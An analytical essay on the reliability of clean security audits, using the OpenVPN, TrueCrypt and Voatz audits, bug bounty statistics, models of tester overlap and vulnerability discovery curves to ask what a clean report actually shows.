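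Cryptography Engineering was the first to audit OpenVPN 2.4 and found "no major vulnerabilities", according to the *OpenVPN 2.4 Evaluation Summary and Report* (2017), published by the audit's sponsor, Private Internet Access. The reviewers read the core code for errors common in C, such as using memory after releasing it. They also ran OpenVPN with AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors in a running program, and found none in the configurations they tried. The report was clean in the sense that its eight findings were of low or medium severity.

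The French firm Quarkslab put three engineers on the code for a total of 50 working days. *OpenVPN 2.4.0 Security Assessment* (2017) lists one high-severity flaw, which let anyone shut down a server without logging in by sending it a packet of an unexpected size. A second, medium-severity flaw let a logged-in user do the same by other means. None of Cryptography Engineering's eight findings appears from its title to describe either flaw, although that firm had also examined the code that sets up a connection.

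Both reports came out on 11 May 2017. The next day the researcher Guido Vranken began sending OpenVPN's developers reports of his own, and by 22 May he had reported four more vulnerabilities. He described them in *The OpenVPN post-audit bug bonanza* (2017):

| Where the flaw lay | What an attacker could do | When it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of IPv6 packets | Shut down the server | IPv6 and a packet-size option were on |
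| Login to an NTLM proxy | Crash the client or read some of its memory | The client connected through such a proxy |
| Reading a user name from a certificate | Use up the server's memory | The server used a particular certificate option |
| Recording certificate details | Crash the server | The server used another option and the mbed TLS library, and the attacker had a validly signed certificate |

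The proxy flaw was a small error in how OpenVPN read one byte. During login, the proxy (a server that relays the client's traffic) sends a message in which that byte gives the position of certain data. OpenVPN treated the byte as a number from −128 to 127, so if a proxy sent the value 200, OpenVPN looked 56 bytes before the start of the message. It copied whatever was there and sent it to the proxy. Vranken warned that this could include the user's password, which OpenVPN kept in the same region of memory.

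These flaws were within the auditors' scope. Cryptography Engineering listed both NTLM proxies and the certificate option in the third row among the features it had reviewed. Quarkslab's audit covered the OpenVPN 2.4.0 source code and excluded only the cryptographic libraries. Vranken worked on version 2.4.2, which came out after the audits, but SecurityWeek's *OpenVPN Patches Remotely Exploitable Vulnerabilities* reports that the developers also had to fix the older 2.3 series. Most of the flaws were therefore probably already in the code that the auditors read.

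Vranken found most of the flaws with a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. He argued that nobody can keep enough of a complicated program in mind to verify it by reading, and that clients worried about memory errors in C should pay for fuzzing instead.

Quarkslab's auditors had also run libFuzzer, the fuzzer Vranken used, on some functions and found nothing. They explained that they could not use it widely because many functions depend on the rest of the program and would need rewriting first. Vranken did that rewriting. He replaced the instructions that read from the network with ones that took data from the fuzzer, and stopped OpenVPN from changing the computer's network settings. He also disabled many internal checks that would have ended a run within seconds, and had the fuzzer call related functions in constantly changing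 sequences. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that testers "used libFuzzer" unless the report also lists the functions they reached.

Quarkslab had concluded from its tests and the developers' careful habits that memory errors were unlikely in OpenVPN, but three of the four flaws Vranken later found were memory errors.

Six flaws from these searches received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Quarkslab found two, Cryptography Engineering apparently found none, and Vranken found the other four. Vranken could not have found Quarkslab's two because OpenVPN 2.4.2 had already fixed them. Quarkslab therefore found at most about a third of such flaws, and a smaller share if others remained. Vranken thought others might remain, and warned in *OpenVPN fuzzers released* (2017) that his fuzzers did not cover all the code.

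In the auditors' favour, all four of Vranken's flaws depended on particular options, and both firms had acknowledged that OpenVPN has a great many. Cryptography Engineering had concentrated on the most common configurations, and Quarkslab had said that auditing every configuration was difficult. Vranken also called his work "an extensive effort" without giving his hours, so nobody can tell how much the auditors would have found in the same time.

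### OpenVPN nine years later

In 2026, four researchers from Security Research Labs audited the release candidates of OpenVPN 2.7 for 16 weeks. They reported 18 issues, one of them critical, although Heuse writes in *OpenVPN 2.7 security audit* that they had expected to read clean code for weeks and find nothing.

The critical flaw was in a check that should reject forged packets. For each packet, the server calculates several session numbers that could be correct and should accept the packet if any of them matches. The comparison function returns zero for a match, but the code treated every nonzero result as a match. Because the server compares several numbers, at least one nearly always differs, so forged packets passed. An attacker without an account could send enough of them to exhaust the server's resources.

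Google had been fuzzing OpenVPN for years without finding this flaw. Heuse found that some of the fuzzers no longer compiled and that they covered only a small part of the program. Even a working fuzzer could easily have missed the flaw, because a server that accepts a forged packet doesn't crash. The team wrote three new fuzzers, but most of its findings, including this flaw in 2026, came from people reading code. In 2017, fuzzing had found flaws that readers missed.

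A developer introduced the critical flaw in May 2022, so the 2017 auditors could not have missed it. The flaw was present when the security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenVPN in 2023, but Heuse does not say whether that audit covered this check. Over a third of the 18 issues were in a Windows component, and Heuse concedes that much of its code was new.

Heuse credits the result to the team's varied backgrounds and to a detailed list of possible attacks that it drew up before reading any code. That may be right, but the team also had more time. If all four worked full time, they spent 64 person-weeks on OpenVPN, while Quarkslab spent ten. Heuse also writes that the two earlier audits found only low-severity issues, but Quarkslab found a high-severity one.

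Some of the earlier reassurance held up. Matthew Green, who led the Cryptography Engineering audit, focused on the cryptography and the quality of the software. Private Internet Access's *OpenVPN 2.4.2 fixes critical issues discovered in OpenVPN audit reports* records that he called the repaired version "technically sound". The 2026 team also judged the core protocol favorably, and most of the flaws it found were in the surrounding code.

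### TrueCrypt: the same version, nineteen months apart

TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, is a clearer case than OpenVPN because its code did not change between the first review and the later discovery of flaws.

The Open Crypto Audit Project raised money from the public for a review of TrueCrypt 7.1a. In January and February 2014, two engineers from iSEC Partners reviewed its Windows driver, which runs in the kernel with full control of the machine, and the code that starts the computer. According to NCC Group, the project kept the scope narrow to avoid overstretching its resources. Their report, *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Security Assessment* (Junestam and Guigo, 2014), lists 11 issues, none of high severity. The engineers found no sign of a deliberate back door but judged the code quality to be poor.

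A second team reviewed TrueCrypt's encryption a year later and reported four issues, two of them high severity (Balducci, Devlin and Ritter, 2015, *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Cryptographic Review*).

In September 2015, James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, reported two more flaws in the Windows driver. Either one let an ordinary user gain more control over the computer. Writing on behalf of VeraCrypt, a successor program that had inherited both flaws, Idrassi (2015) called the first critical in *CVE Request*. The flaws were outside the scope of the second team, which had agreed to examine only the encryption, but iSEC's scope explicitly included ways for a local user to gain the powers of the kernel.

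Forshaw (2015) explained how the critical flaw worked:

1. A user asks the driver to open an encrypted volume as drive C, which Windows already uses for its own files.
2. The driver checks whether the letter is free by trying to open the existing entry for C. If it gets any error, it assumes there is no such entry.
3. The attacker has created an object of the wrong type under that name. The driver gets an error and concludes that C is free.
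4. After some further steps, the attacker's volume replaces the real drive C for the whole computer. Windows services with full powers then load the attacker's files as if they belonged to Windows.

Forshaw inferred from the code that the auditors had probably not known about this kind of attack. Nearly every Windows driver creates a similar entry when it starts, which is safe because Windows runs that step in a process that ordinary users cannot influence. TrueCrypt created its entry at a user's request, which was not safe. A reviewer who had seen the harmless version many times could easily have overlooked this one. Most of the misses in Finifter's review came from lapses or unread code, but here the likely cause was a gap in knowledge that many other reviewers would have shared.

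The news coverage exaggerated both the audit's result and the flaw's severity. *TrueCrypt Windows encryption app has critical security flaws* quotes Forshaw's remark that iSEC had reviewed "this specific code" and that such flaws are easy to miss. But it also claims that the audit found no errors, when iSEC had listed 11 issues. It says the new flaws would give attackers full access to a user's data, but Forshaw wrote that the critical flaw did not directly affect the security of encrypted volumes at rest. Someone who stole a switched-off laptop could not have used the flaw to read the disk.

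### Voatz: reviews that left out the server

Voatz is a smartphone app that some US voters used in pilot elections. Voatz's *Security Audits* describes assessments by several independent parties and extensive reviews of the source code. In December 2019, Voatz and Tusk Philanthropies, which had helped pay for the pilots, hired Trail of Bits for a fuller assessment. The firm received more than 168,000 lines of code, and Trail of Bits' *Voatz* (2020) reports 12 weeks of effort.

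Government Technology reported that Trail of Bits' *Voatz Security Assessment* (2020) produced 79 findings, a third of them high-severity. The assessment lists an administrator's password for Voatz's Amazon account, written into the source code, and a fixed key for encrypting ballot receipts.

*Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (Trail of Bits, 2020) states that, to the firm's knowledge, no earlier assessment had been meant to look for flaws in the core server and the software behind it. If so, flaws there are not evidence of how good the earlier reviewers were. A favourable review of the app could still establish little about an election that also depended on a server.

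Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already published serious findings about Voatz. They had no access to the company's server, so they reverse-engineered the app and built a mock-up of the server. Voatz disputed their results, but StateScoop reports that Trail of Bits confirmed them using the real code. The MIT findings count as misses by earlier reviewers only if those reviewers had agreed to examine the same parts of the system.

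StateScoop also quotes Trail of Bits' judgement that the code contained almost none of the common security mistakes. Voatz says its audits focus on lists of common risks from OWASP and similar bodies but also go beyond them. A tester who kept strictly to such lists might therefore have reported very little, even though the system had about 26 high-severity flaws.

Vice quotes Trail of Bits as saying it believed other vulnerabilities remained, partly because it had found so many and partly because it had no running test system and lacked some of the code.

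### Why failed reviews are the ones people hear about

These cases do not show how often clean reports turn out to be wrong. The OpenVPN and TrueCrypt cases are well known because someone found flaws after an audit. If Vranken's fuzzers had run for a month without a crash, he probably would not have written about it, and few people would have read it if he had.

Suppose five programs make the news because an outsider found a serious flaw after a clean report. If outsiders re-examined ten programs with clean reports, half of those reports were wrong, but if they re-examined 1,000, only 0.5% were. The news stories would be the same in both cases, because only the successful searches appear in them.

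Outsiders don't choose which programs to examine at random either. They may prefer famous ones, or ones with a reputation for poor code, such as TrueCrypt after iSEC published its criticism. That would make clean reports look less reliable than they are. But criminals who find a flaw after a clean report keep quiet about it, and many programs are never examined again. Both make clean reports look more reliable than they are. The famous cases alone don't show which effect is larger.

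The benefits of reviews are also hard to see, because a successful audit leaves no break-in to report. The high-severity flaw that Quarkslab found could have let strangers shut down OpenVPN servers around the world, but the developers released a fix on the day the report came out.

Comparing audited and unaudited programs would supply the missing denominator, but the result could easily mislead. Suppose thieves rob 30 of 1,000 audited smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) and 20 of 1,000 unaudited ones. This could happen even if audits help, because audited contracts may hold more money and attract more thieves. If thieves made a serious attempt on 300 of the audited contracts and only 50 of the unaudited ones, they robbed 10% of the audited contracts they tried and 40% of the unaudited ones. Even then, the audits might explain little of the difference, since developers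 who pay for an audit may write better code in the first place.

Starting from the clean reports would be more informative. A researcher could pick 20 at random from all the clean reports a firm issued in one year and pay a second team to examine the same parts of the same system versions. If the second team found a serious flaw in three of the 20 systems, at least 15% of the sampled reports would have been wrong.

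### What the cases mean for the three views

Two clean reports by competent reviewers, from Cryptography Engineering and iSEC, missed flaws within their scope. Sceptics can point to these, but a handful of famous failures cannot show how often clean reports are wrong, and that rate determines whether a clean report is weak evidence.

For the same reason, the cases give no detection probability that an owner could put into Bayes' theorem, so they are of limited use for measuring the strength of the evidence.

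The third view holds up best, provided it describes effort by method and by part of the system. It is still true that iSEC's engineers read TrueCrypt's driver and found no high-severity flaw, and that Quarkslab fuzzed certain OpenVPN functions and found nothing. Counting days is much less useful. Quarkslab's engineers put 50 days of work into OpenVPN and reported some flaws, but one unpaid researcher who had rebuilt parts of it for his fuzzer then found four more. About 80 evaluations of Infineon's chips had likewise missed the flaw that Roche found by measuring them in a new way.

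## How the number and variety of testers affects what is found

Vranken found four flaws in OpenVPN that two audit firms had missed. Perhaps any capable additional tester would have found some of them, in which case an owner who wants more flaws found should hire more testers. But if it mattered that Vranken worked differently from the auditors, the owner should look for someone who works differently from the testers already hired.

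### Given enough eyeballs

The best-known argument for having many testers comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who studied how Linus Torvalds ran the development of Linux. Torvalds sometimes released more than one version a day and left many users to look for bugs. In *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond summed up the lesson as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He also put it more carefully, writing that with enough testers and developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem and someone will see how to fix it.

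Raymond thought that because people have different tools and habits, a larger crowd is more likely to include someone who finds a given bug easy, even if it is difficult for most people. If one user in 100 would notice a bug, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including someone who would, and a group of 500 has about a 99% chance. Adding people makes no difference if the kind of people who join would never notice the bug.

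Raymond's main evidence was that Linux worked. He argued that if he were wrong, such a complex system, with so many people changing it, should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That is a reasonable argument about bugs that crash computers, because users notice them. But a security flaw may have no effect until somebody attacks it, so a system can run smoothly for years with many such flaws. Linux still contained the flaw that Heelan found by hand and the similar one that o3 reported.

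### Why a new tester finds new flaws

*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) helps explain why a fresh tester can be so productive. It compares testing to natural selection. A species loses the genetic defects that matter in its environment and keeps the others, which may prove harmful when the environment changes. Similarly, testing removes the bugs that the tests trigger and leaves the rest. Brady and colleagues proved, under fairly general assumptions, that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with the tests.

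Suppose a team makes 1,000 bookings on the hospital's website and never cancels one. The booking pages improve quickly at first, and then the team finds fewer and fewer flaws. The cancellation pages remain untested, so the next tester may find a serious flaw there within minutes. Brady and colleagues reported much the same from their own experience of software development, though they gave no figures. When one team passed "tested" software to another tester, that tester often found important bugs quite quickly.

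They also suggested that different testers should work at the same time rather than one after another, because each would then find bugs more often. This is true, but the testers will find some of the same bugs. If the website has 100 flaws and each of two testers independently finds half of those present, testers working in turn find 50 and then 25. Testers working at the same time find 50 each, including 25 that both find. The hospital learns of 75 flaws either way. Parallel testing reveals them sooner, but the hospital also has to deal with 25 repeated reports.

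### Thirty-five bug bounties

Bug bounties offer a way to study much larger groups of testers. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the rewards paid by 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside researchers. They report three patterns:

- The number of rewarded flaws grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10. A programme with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many flaws, or 26% more per researcher.
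- Each researcher found a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Most found few, and the paper's text puts the upper limit at about 40, though a caption gives 400.
- The number of discoveries fell after launch as time to the power −0.4. A typical programme received about 40% as many in its tenth week as in its first, and 16% as many in its hundredth.

A possible explanation for these patterns is that each person finds a few flaws in a programme and then can't find more or loses interest. The total would then depend mainly on how many people take part. Many join at the launch, and discoveries fall as they leave and fewer newcomers replace them.

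To explain why researchers would leave a programme, Maillart and colleagues also calculated the expected payoff, which is the total reward for a given number of flaws multiplied by the chance of finding that many. Within one programme, this payoff was about 65% lower at the tenth flaw than at the first, but across all programmes together it was about 55% higher. Researchers can therefore expect to earn more by moving to another programme than by continuing to search the same one.

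If a hospital's bug bounty program receives 40 valid reports in the first month and one in the twelfth, reports may have fallen because fewer researchers were looking rather than because few flaws remained.

Maillart and colleagues saw the limit on each person's discoveries as support for Brady's theory, which they took to mean that each researcher is a slightly different environment for the software. We would expect this limit if the theory were right, but it would also appear among researchers with identical skills if they left when a new programme offered easier money.

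### What the power of 1.10 does not establish

The link between the number of researchers and the number of flaws found is a correlation across programmes. A company with a large, badly written website has more flaws to find, so more people succeed there, and a company that pays well may attract both more people and more effort. The data also cover only rewards, so the researchers counted were apparently those who had earned at least one. Without data on the people who searched and found nothing, nobody can calculate what one more searcher would add.

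Even the small excess over 1 may arise because a few people find far more than the rest. A large crowd is more likely than a small one to include one of them, which raises its average. The pattern also cannot continue indefinitely on a single unchanging system, such as the hospital's website, because it has a limited number of flaws to find.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, had better data. Ng worked for HackerOne, and they used the company's records of more than 50,000 valid reports from both private and public programmes. They estimated that raising rewards by 10% brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports. Zhao and colleagues (2015) had also found that higher-paying programmes received more reports. If the effect is as small as Sridhar and Ng estimate, higher pay probably explains little of Maillart's result, and differences in the number of flaws may explain more.

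Comparing public programmes with private ones, which only invited researchers can join, gives a rough check on the value of extra people. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that public programmes engage 3.5 times as many researchers on average. If valid reports rise with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, public programmes should receive about four times as many. In one of Sridhar and Ng's regressions, they received only about one more valid report a month than comparable private programmes, while the median programme received four. (The variable's name suggests that the private programmes received more, which would make the extra people look even less useful.) Companies invite researchers partly for their skills, so a small private group may be more capable than a public crowd.

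### Do the reports really dry up?

Sridhar and Ng agree with Maillart that older programmes receive fewer reports. They found that a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. By contrast, Walshe and Simpson plotted six programmes in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* and judged that the rate of discovery stayed fairly constant after the initial rush.

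These findings are compatible. If discoveries fall as time to the power −0.4, they drop by 60% between the first week and the tenth, but by only 24% between the fiftieth and the hundredth. On a graph covering several years, the rate would look almost steady. Some programmes also depart from the average. In Maillart's data, Twitter's rate hardly changed, and that of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

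The studies disagree more seriously about whether new programmes draw researchers away from old ones. Maillart and colleagues found that each programme launched in a given month was associated with 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect. They objected that companies may join because existing programmes are receiving many reports, but this would make launches and reports rise together, which would hide the effect Maillart and colleagues found rather than create it. Their suggestion that HackerOne recruited more researchers as it grew seems more promising.

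### A few people make many of the reports

According to Walshe and Simpson, HackerOne's top hundred users had submitted 40,690 of its almost 72,000 reports by early 2019, and the top five had submitted nearly 10%. They also report that over half of the researchers in the data Zhao and colleagues used had submitted only one report.

Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* uses a study by Ellis and colleagues of 61 HackerOne programmes and Facebook's own bounty to argue that a company might as well hire the best people as consultants. In the study, the 7% of participants with ten or more flaws earned 1,622 bounties, and the other 93% earned 2,523. The top group was far more productive per person, but the others still found 61% of the rewarded flaws. A company that had hired only the top group would have missed any of those flaws that the group could not have found itself. The figures do not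 show how many that is. Trail of Bits sells code audits, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

There is better evidence that outsiders find different things from insiders. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 21,000 security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Among reports that affected the version in general use, one family of memory errors accounted for 43% of those made by hand by Google's staff and 22% of those from outsiders. Outsiders reported relatively more flaws in the user interface. These differences may reflect the two groups' assignments and interests, but Google learned of a wider range of flaws by having both.

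However, even with this large and varied crowd, the flaws reported by staff and those reported by outsiders both differed significantly from the 170 flaws that Sivagnanam and colleagues identified as exploited by attackers. Those 170 come only from attacks that somebody noticed, so the full set of exploited flaws may differ from them too.

### The cost of reading the reports

Public programmes also receive about ten times as many invalid reports as private ones, according to Sridhar and Ng. Trail of Bits cites a figure that 4% to 5% of reports to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. At 4%, staff read 25 reports on average for each one that qualifies.

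AI models can make this worse. Someone who cannot find flaws can ask a model for a convincing description of one and submit it within minutes, hoping for a reward. If only about one report in 50 is useful, as in Heelan's larger test of o3, and the hospital's staff need half an hour to check each report, they will spend about 25 hours for every real flaw they confirm. If they have ten hours a week for this, they will confirm one about every two and a half weeks, while reports of other real flaws wait in the queue.

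The owner can cut the number of bad reports by inviting only people with a good record, but this excludes newcomers, and many researchers only ever send one report. Requiring a working attack with each report keeps out invented flaws, but also excludes people who notice a real weakness and cannot exploit it. Ending payments removes the reason to send junk, but may also drive away good researchers. Sridhar and Ng's estimate doesn't show how many would stay, because it is based on differences in pay between programmes that all pay something.

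### Two testers with the same blind spot

The value of an extra tester depends on how often that tester misses the same flaws as the others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed the mathematics for this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a study of software reliability. Engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, one version might work where another failed. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even independently written versions tend to fail together. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same reasoning to the search for flaws in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

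Let *m* be the chance that a tester misses a particular flaw. Two testers who are alike and work separately both miss it with probability *m*². Some flaws are harder to find than others, so *m* varies. Averaged over all the flaws, the chance that both testers miss one is

E[*m*²] = E[*m*]² + Var(*m*).

E[*m*] is the average miss rate, and the variance, Var(*m*), measures how much *m* differs from flaw to flaw. Multiplying the two testers' average miss rates gives E[*m*]², which leaves out the variance. Because a variance is never negative, this estimate is too optimistic unless every flaw is equally hard to find.

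If one tester misses a flaw, it is probably one of the harder ones, so the other tester is likely to miss it too. This table compares three websites on which every tester finds half of the flaws on average:

| Chance that a tester misses a flaw | Missed by one tester | By two | By five | By ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every flaw | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% for half the flaws, 80% for the rest | 50% | 34% | 16% | 5% |
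| 0% for half the flaws, 100% for the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An owner with a report from only one tester cannot tell which row applies. On the last website, even ten testers find no more than one. The flaw that many evaluations of Infineon's chips missed was probably close to the bottom row.

### Testers who complement each other

Two testers can also do better than independence. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If *m*_A and *m*_B are the chances that methods A and B miss a flaw, the chance that both miss it is, on average,

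E[*m*_A] × E[*m*_B] + Cov(*m*_A, *m*_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same flaws are hard for both methods, and negative if the flaws that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose half of the hospital's flaws are in the database and half in the booking rules. Method A misses 20% of the database flaws and 80% of the booking-rule flaws, and method B does the reverse. Each method misses half of the flaws, but together they miss 16%, compared with 25% if they were independent and 34% if the hospital used method A twice.

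Littlewood and colleagues thought such gains were more likely in the search for flaws than in separately written programs. Elder's results for OpenMRS fit this. Static analysis found 823 of the 1,033 known flaws and exploratory testing found 185. If the two methods were independent, about 147 flaws should have turned up in both sets, but at most one did. The expected overlap would be smaller if OpenMRS also had flaws that no method found, but it would fall to one only if OpenMRS had about 150,000 flaws in total.

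A second method is less useful if it mainly finds more trivial flaws. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can be very good at finding faults that hardly ever cause a failure and poor at finding the ones that cause most failures. An owner should therefore compare how two testers do on serious flaws to judge whether they complement each other. Most of the flaws that static analysis found in OpenMRS were less severe, so the gain in serious flaws was much smaller than the gain in all flaws.

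### Does a hundred copies of an AI model count as a hundred testers?

An owner can run a hundred copies of one AI model far more easily than hire a hundred people. For some flaws, the copies are as useful as a hundred people. Since o3 found Heelan's login flaw in 8% of runs, a hundred runs would be almost certain to find it. But if a model never recognises a certain kind of flaw, all hundred copies will miss it.

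The formula for two alike testers covers both cases. Copies with the same instructions have exactly the same chance *m* of missing each flaw, and extra runs help only if *m* is below 100%. A hundred people drawn from a varied profession differ in what they know, so there are probably fewer flaws that all of them would miss. They still miss some of the same flaws, as the ten professionals did when their browsers would not load the old Dell controller's page.

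Suppose the hospital's website has two flaws, and a model finds one of them in 8% of runs and never finds the other. A hundred runs will find one flaw on average. If the hospital instead stops after 36 runs and adds one human tester with a 30% chance of finding each flaw, it can expect to find about 1.27. After the first few dozen runs, adding even a mediocre tester of a different kind increases the expected number of flaws found more than running the same model another 64 times.

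An owner can also try to make the copies less alike by giving them different tools, instructions or parts of the code. O3's much lower success rate on Heelan's larger extract suggests that these choices can matter a great deal. But copies with different instructions may still miss the same flaws, so the owner would have to check whether the runs find different ones.

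## Whether further testing brings diminishing returns

Suppose the hospital has its appointments website tested every year and fixes whatever the testers report. The first test finds 12 serious flaws, the second finds 5, the third finds 1, and the fourth finds none. That could mean no serious flaws remain, or that the testers have run out of ideas for finding them.

In terms of Bayes' theorem, either the repairs have lowered *p*, the probability of a serious flaw before the test, or *d*, the detection probability, has fallen because these testers do not know how to find the remaining flaws. If *p* has fallen to 0.2 and *d* is still 0.5, the chance of a serious flaw after a clean report is 11%. If *p* is still 0.6 and *d* has fallen to 0.1, the chance is 57%. The four reports look the same in both cases, so people who agree on every count in them can still disagree about what the last one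 shows.

### Four curves

A vulnerability discovery model is a formula for how *N*, the number of known flaws in a program, grows with time *t*. The main models make different assumptions about the flaws that nobody has found yet.

The linear model has a constant rate of discovery:

d*N*/d*t* = *r*.

This makes sense if flaws are so numerous that removing some makes no difference to the next search.

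The exponential model starts from a fixed total of *B* flaws, each equally likely to turn up on any given day. The rate then falls in proportion to the number left:

d*N*/d*t* = *λ*(*B* − *N*).

Ross Anderson's example of the million bugs used the same assumption of equal difficulty. In a later paper he let difficulty vary. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, built on the work of Brady and colleagues, and in his model the rate falls as

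d*N*/d*t* = *K*/*t*.

This result could arise if the times needed to find the flaws were spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many flaws taking 10 to 100 hours as 100 to 1,000 hours, and so on. After *t* hours, testers would have found most of the flaws that take less than *t* hours and few of the others. Each doubling of the search time would therefore reveal about the same number of new flaws, and some would always remain.

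Anderson concluded that making attacks easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally. If *K* is 20 and testers have worked for 1,000 hours, an attacker finds 0.02 flaws an hour. Now suppose the owner hides the source code, which makes everyone's search ten times slower. The testers have then done the equivalent of only 100 hours, so an attacker searching at the original speed would find 0.2 flaws an hour. But the attacker is also ten times slower, so the rate is still 0.02.

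The logistic model of Alhazmi and Malaiya adds the searchers' interest:

d*N*/d*t* = *AN*(*B* − *N*).

When a program is new, it has few users and few people look for its flaws. As it spreads, finding a flaw brings more reward and more people search, which the formula represents by the factor *N*. Later the rate drops because fewer flaws remain and because users move to a newer version. The total follows an S-shaped curve,

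*N* = *B*/(*BCe*^(−*ABt*) + 1),

where *C* depends on the starting point. The rate peaks when testers have found half of the flaws.

The table compares the models for a program in which testers are finding 20 flaws a year at the end of its first year. The exponential row assumes that the rate drops by 20% a year, and the logistic row assumes 381 flaws and a peak at five years.

| Flaws found per year after | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
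|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Exponential | 20 | 16 | 8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Anderson | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Logistic | 20 | 28 | 48 | 13 | 0.1 |

On a graph, the linear model is a flat line. The exponential and Anderson curves both slope down and look similar for a decade, and the logistic curve rises and then falls.

After ten years, the exponential and Anderson models give similar rates of discovery but very different predictions of how many flaws are left to find. In the exponential model, 12 flaws remain in total. In Anderson's, testers will find 14 in the next ten years, another 14 in the twenty years after that, and so on. A short clean test in year ten is about equally likely under both models, so it gives the owner almost no evidence about which is right.

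### Old code that keeps yielding flaws

If testing uses up the supply of flaws, the rate of discovery in any one piece of software should fall. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found that the data could not rule out a constant rate over long periods. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, took this to mean that the supply of security bugs is practically inexhaustible.

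That goes further than the finding, because failing to detect a decline in data this noisy is weak evidence that there was none. In the example above, the exponential model has the rate dropping from 20 flaws a year to 16. Even if the true rate were constant, two yearly counts would differ by at least that much by chance about half the time. According to *Time Lag-Based Modelling for Software Vulnerability Exploitation Process*, the trends that Rescorla fitted also suited only some programs. They worked for one version of Red Hat Linux but not for Windows NT 4, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD.

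New code makes it harder to tell whether further testing brings diminishing returns, because each release adds flaws that can hide a decline in the discovery of old ones. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) addressed this by working out when each flaw and line of code entered OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They studied fifteen versions over seven and a half years. At the end, 61% of the lines of code were unchanged from the first version studied, and 62% of the reported flaws had been present in that version. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which these original flaws were reported fell over time.

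So the flaws in OpenBSD were running out, but slowly. An earlier analysis had suggested a quicker decline, but in a note added to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment writes that the larger data set showed depletion starting later and proceeding more slowly.

It is also unclear what share of the flaws the searchers had found. Freedom to Tinker's rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code. In the code that changed with each OpenBSD version, Ozment and Schechter found at most one reported flaw per 30,000 lines. Either OpenBSD's code had at most a tenth as many flaws per line as the rule of thumb predicts, or people had reported at most a tenth of its flaws, or the explanation is a combination of the two.

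In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added Firefox data from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. This is evidence that vulnerabilities were being depleted, at least for the kinds of search people were doing then.

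Other researchers tested how well the formulas predict. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, pointed out that only the models' inventors had systematically validated them. Massacci and Nguyen (2014), in *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models*, compared most of the existing models on flaws in web browsers. The simplest linear model was the most appropriate for the first 6 to 12 months after a release, and models based on the logistic curve were better after that.

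Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough period, so a straight line can be the best forecast for a while even when a program's flaws are running out. The linear model's early success therefore doesn't count against depletion. The logistic models' later success is consistent with depletion, but also with searchers losing interest in an ageing release.

### Years are a poor measure of effort

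All of these tests put calendar time on the horizontal axis, although the amount of searching can vary greatly from year to year. Suppose researchers find ten flaws in the hospital's website in 100 hours of searching in the first half of the year, and five in 40 hours in the second. The drop from ten to five suggests that the supply is shrinking, but the flaws found per hour rose from 0.1 to 0.125. Reports to bug bounties also fall when researchers leave for newer programmes, so a decline there is ambiguous too.

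Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for the related program Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people who fixed flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because additional people fix more flaws, or because people join when there are more flaws to fix. Either way, a drop in the number of fixes could simply mean that fewer people were working on the software.

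The logistic model allows for changing interest, but it doesn't separate that from a decline in the number of flaws left to find. If the discovery rate falls because people have moved to a newer version, *B* is only the number of flaws that people would have made the effort to find.

Experiments can record the effort directly. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), by Jonsson and Olovsson of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, is based on data from intrusion experiments. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded what they did. The hypothesis from this work divides an attack into a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. Under this hypothesis, success during the learning phase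 should be rare and mostly due to luck.

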